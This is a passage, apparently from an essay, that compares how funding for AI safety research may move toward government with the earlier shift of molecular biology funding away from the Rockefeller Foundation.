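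Government funding for AI safety also favours independence, at least for researchers whose work officials want. Molecular biologists benefited from a similar change. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, government and industry had begun to pay for their work on a larger scale by the 1950s, while Weaver planned the foundation's exit and turned its attention to agriculture. The biologists could keep most of their research questions when they changed funders because the same work promised new medicines. Specialists who test AI systems may be able to do the same, but researchers who ask whether governments should allow the most powerful systems at all are more likely to keep needing private donors.
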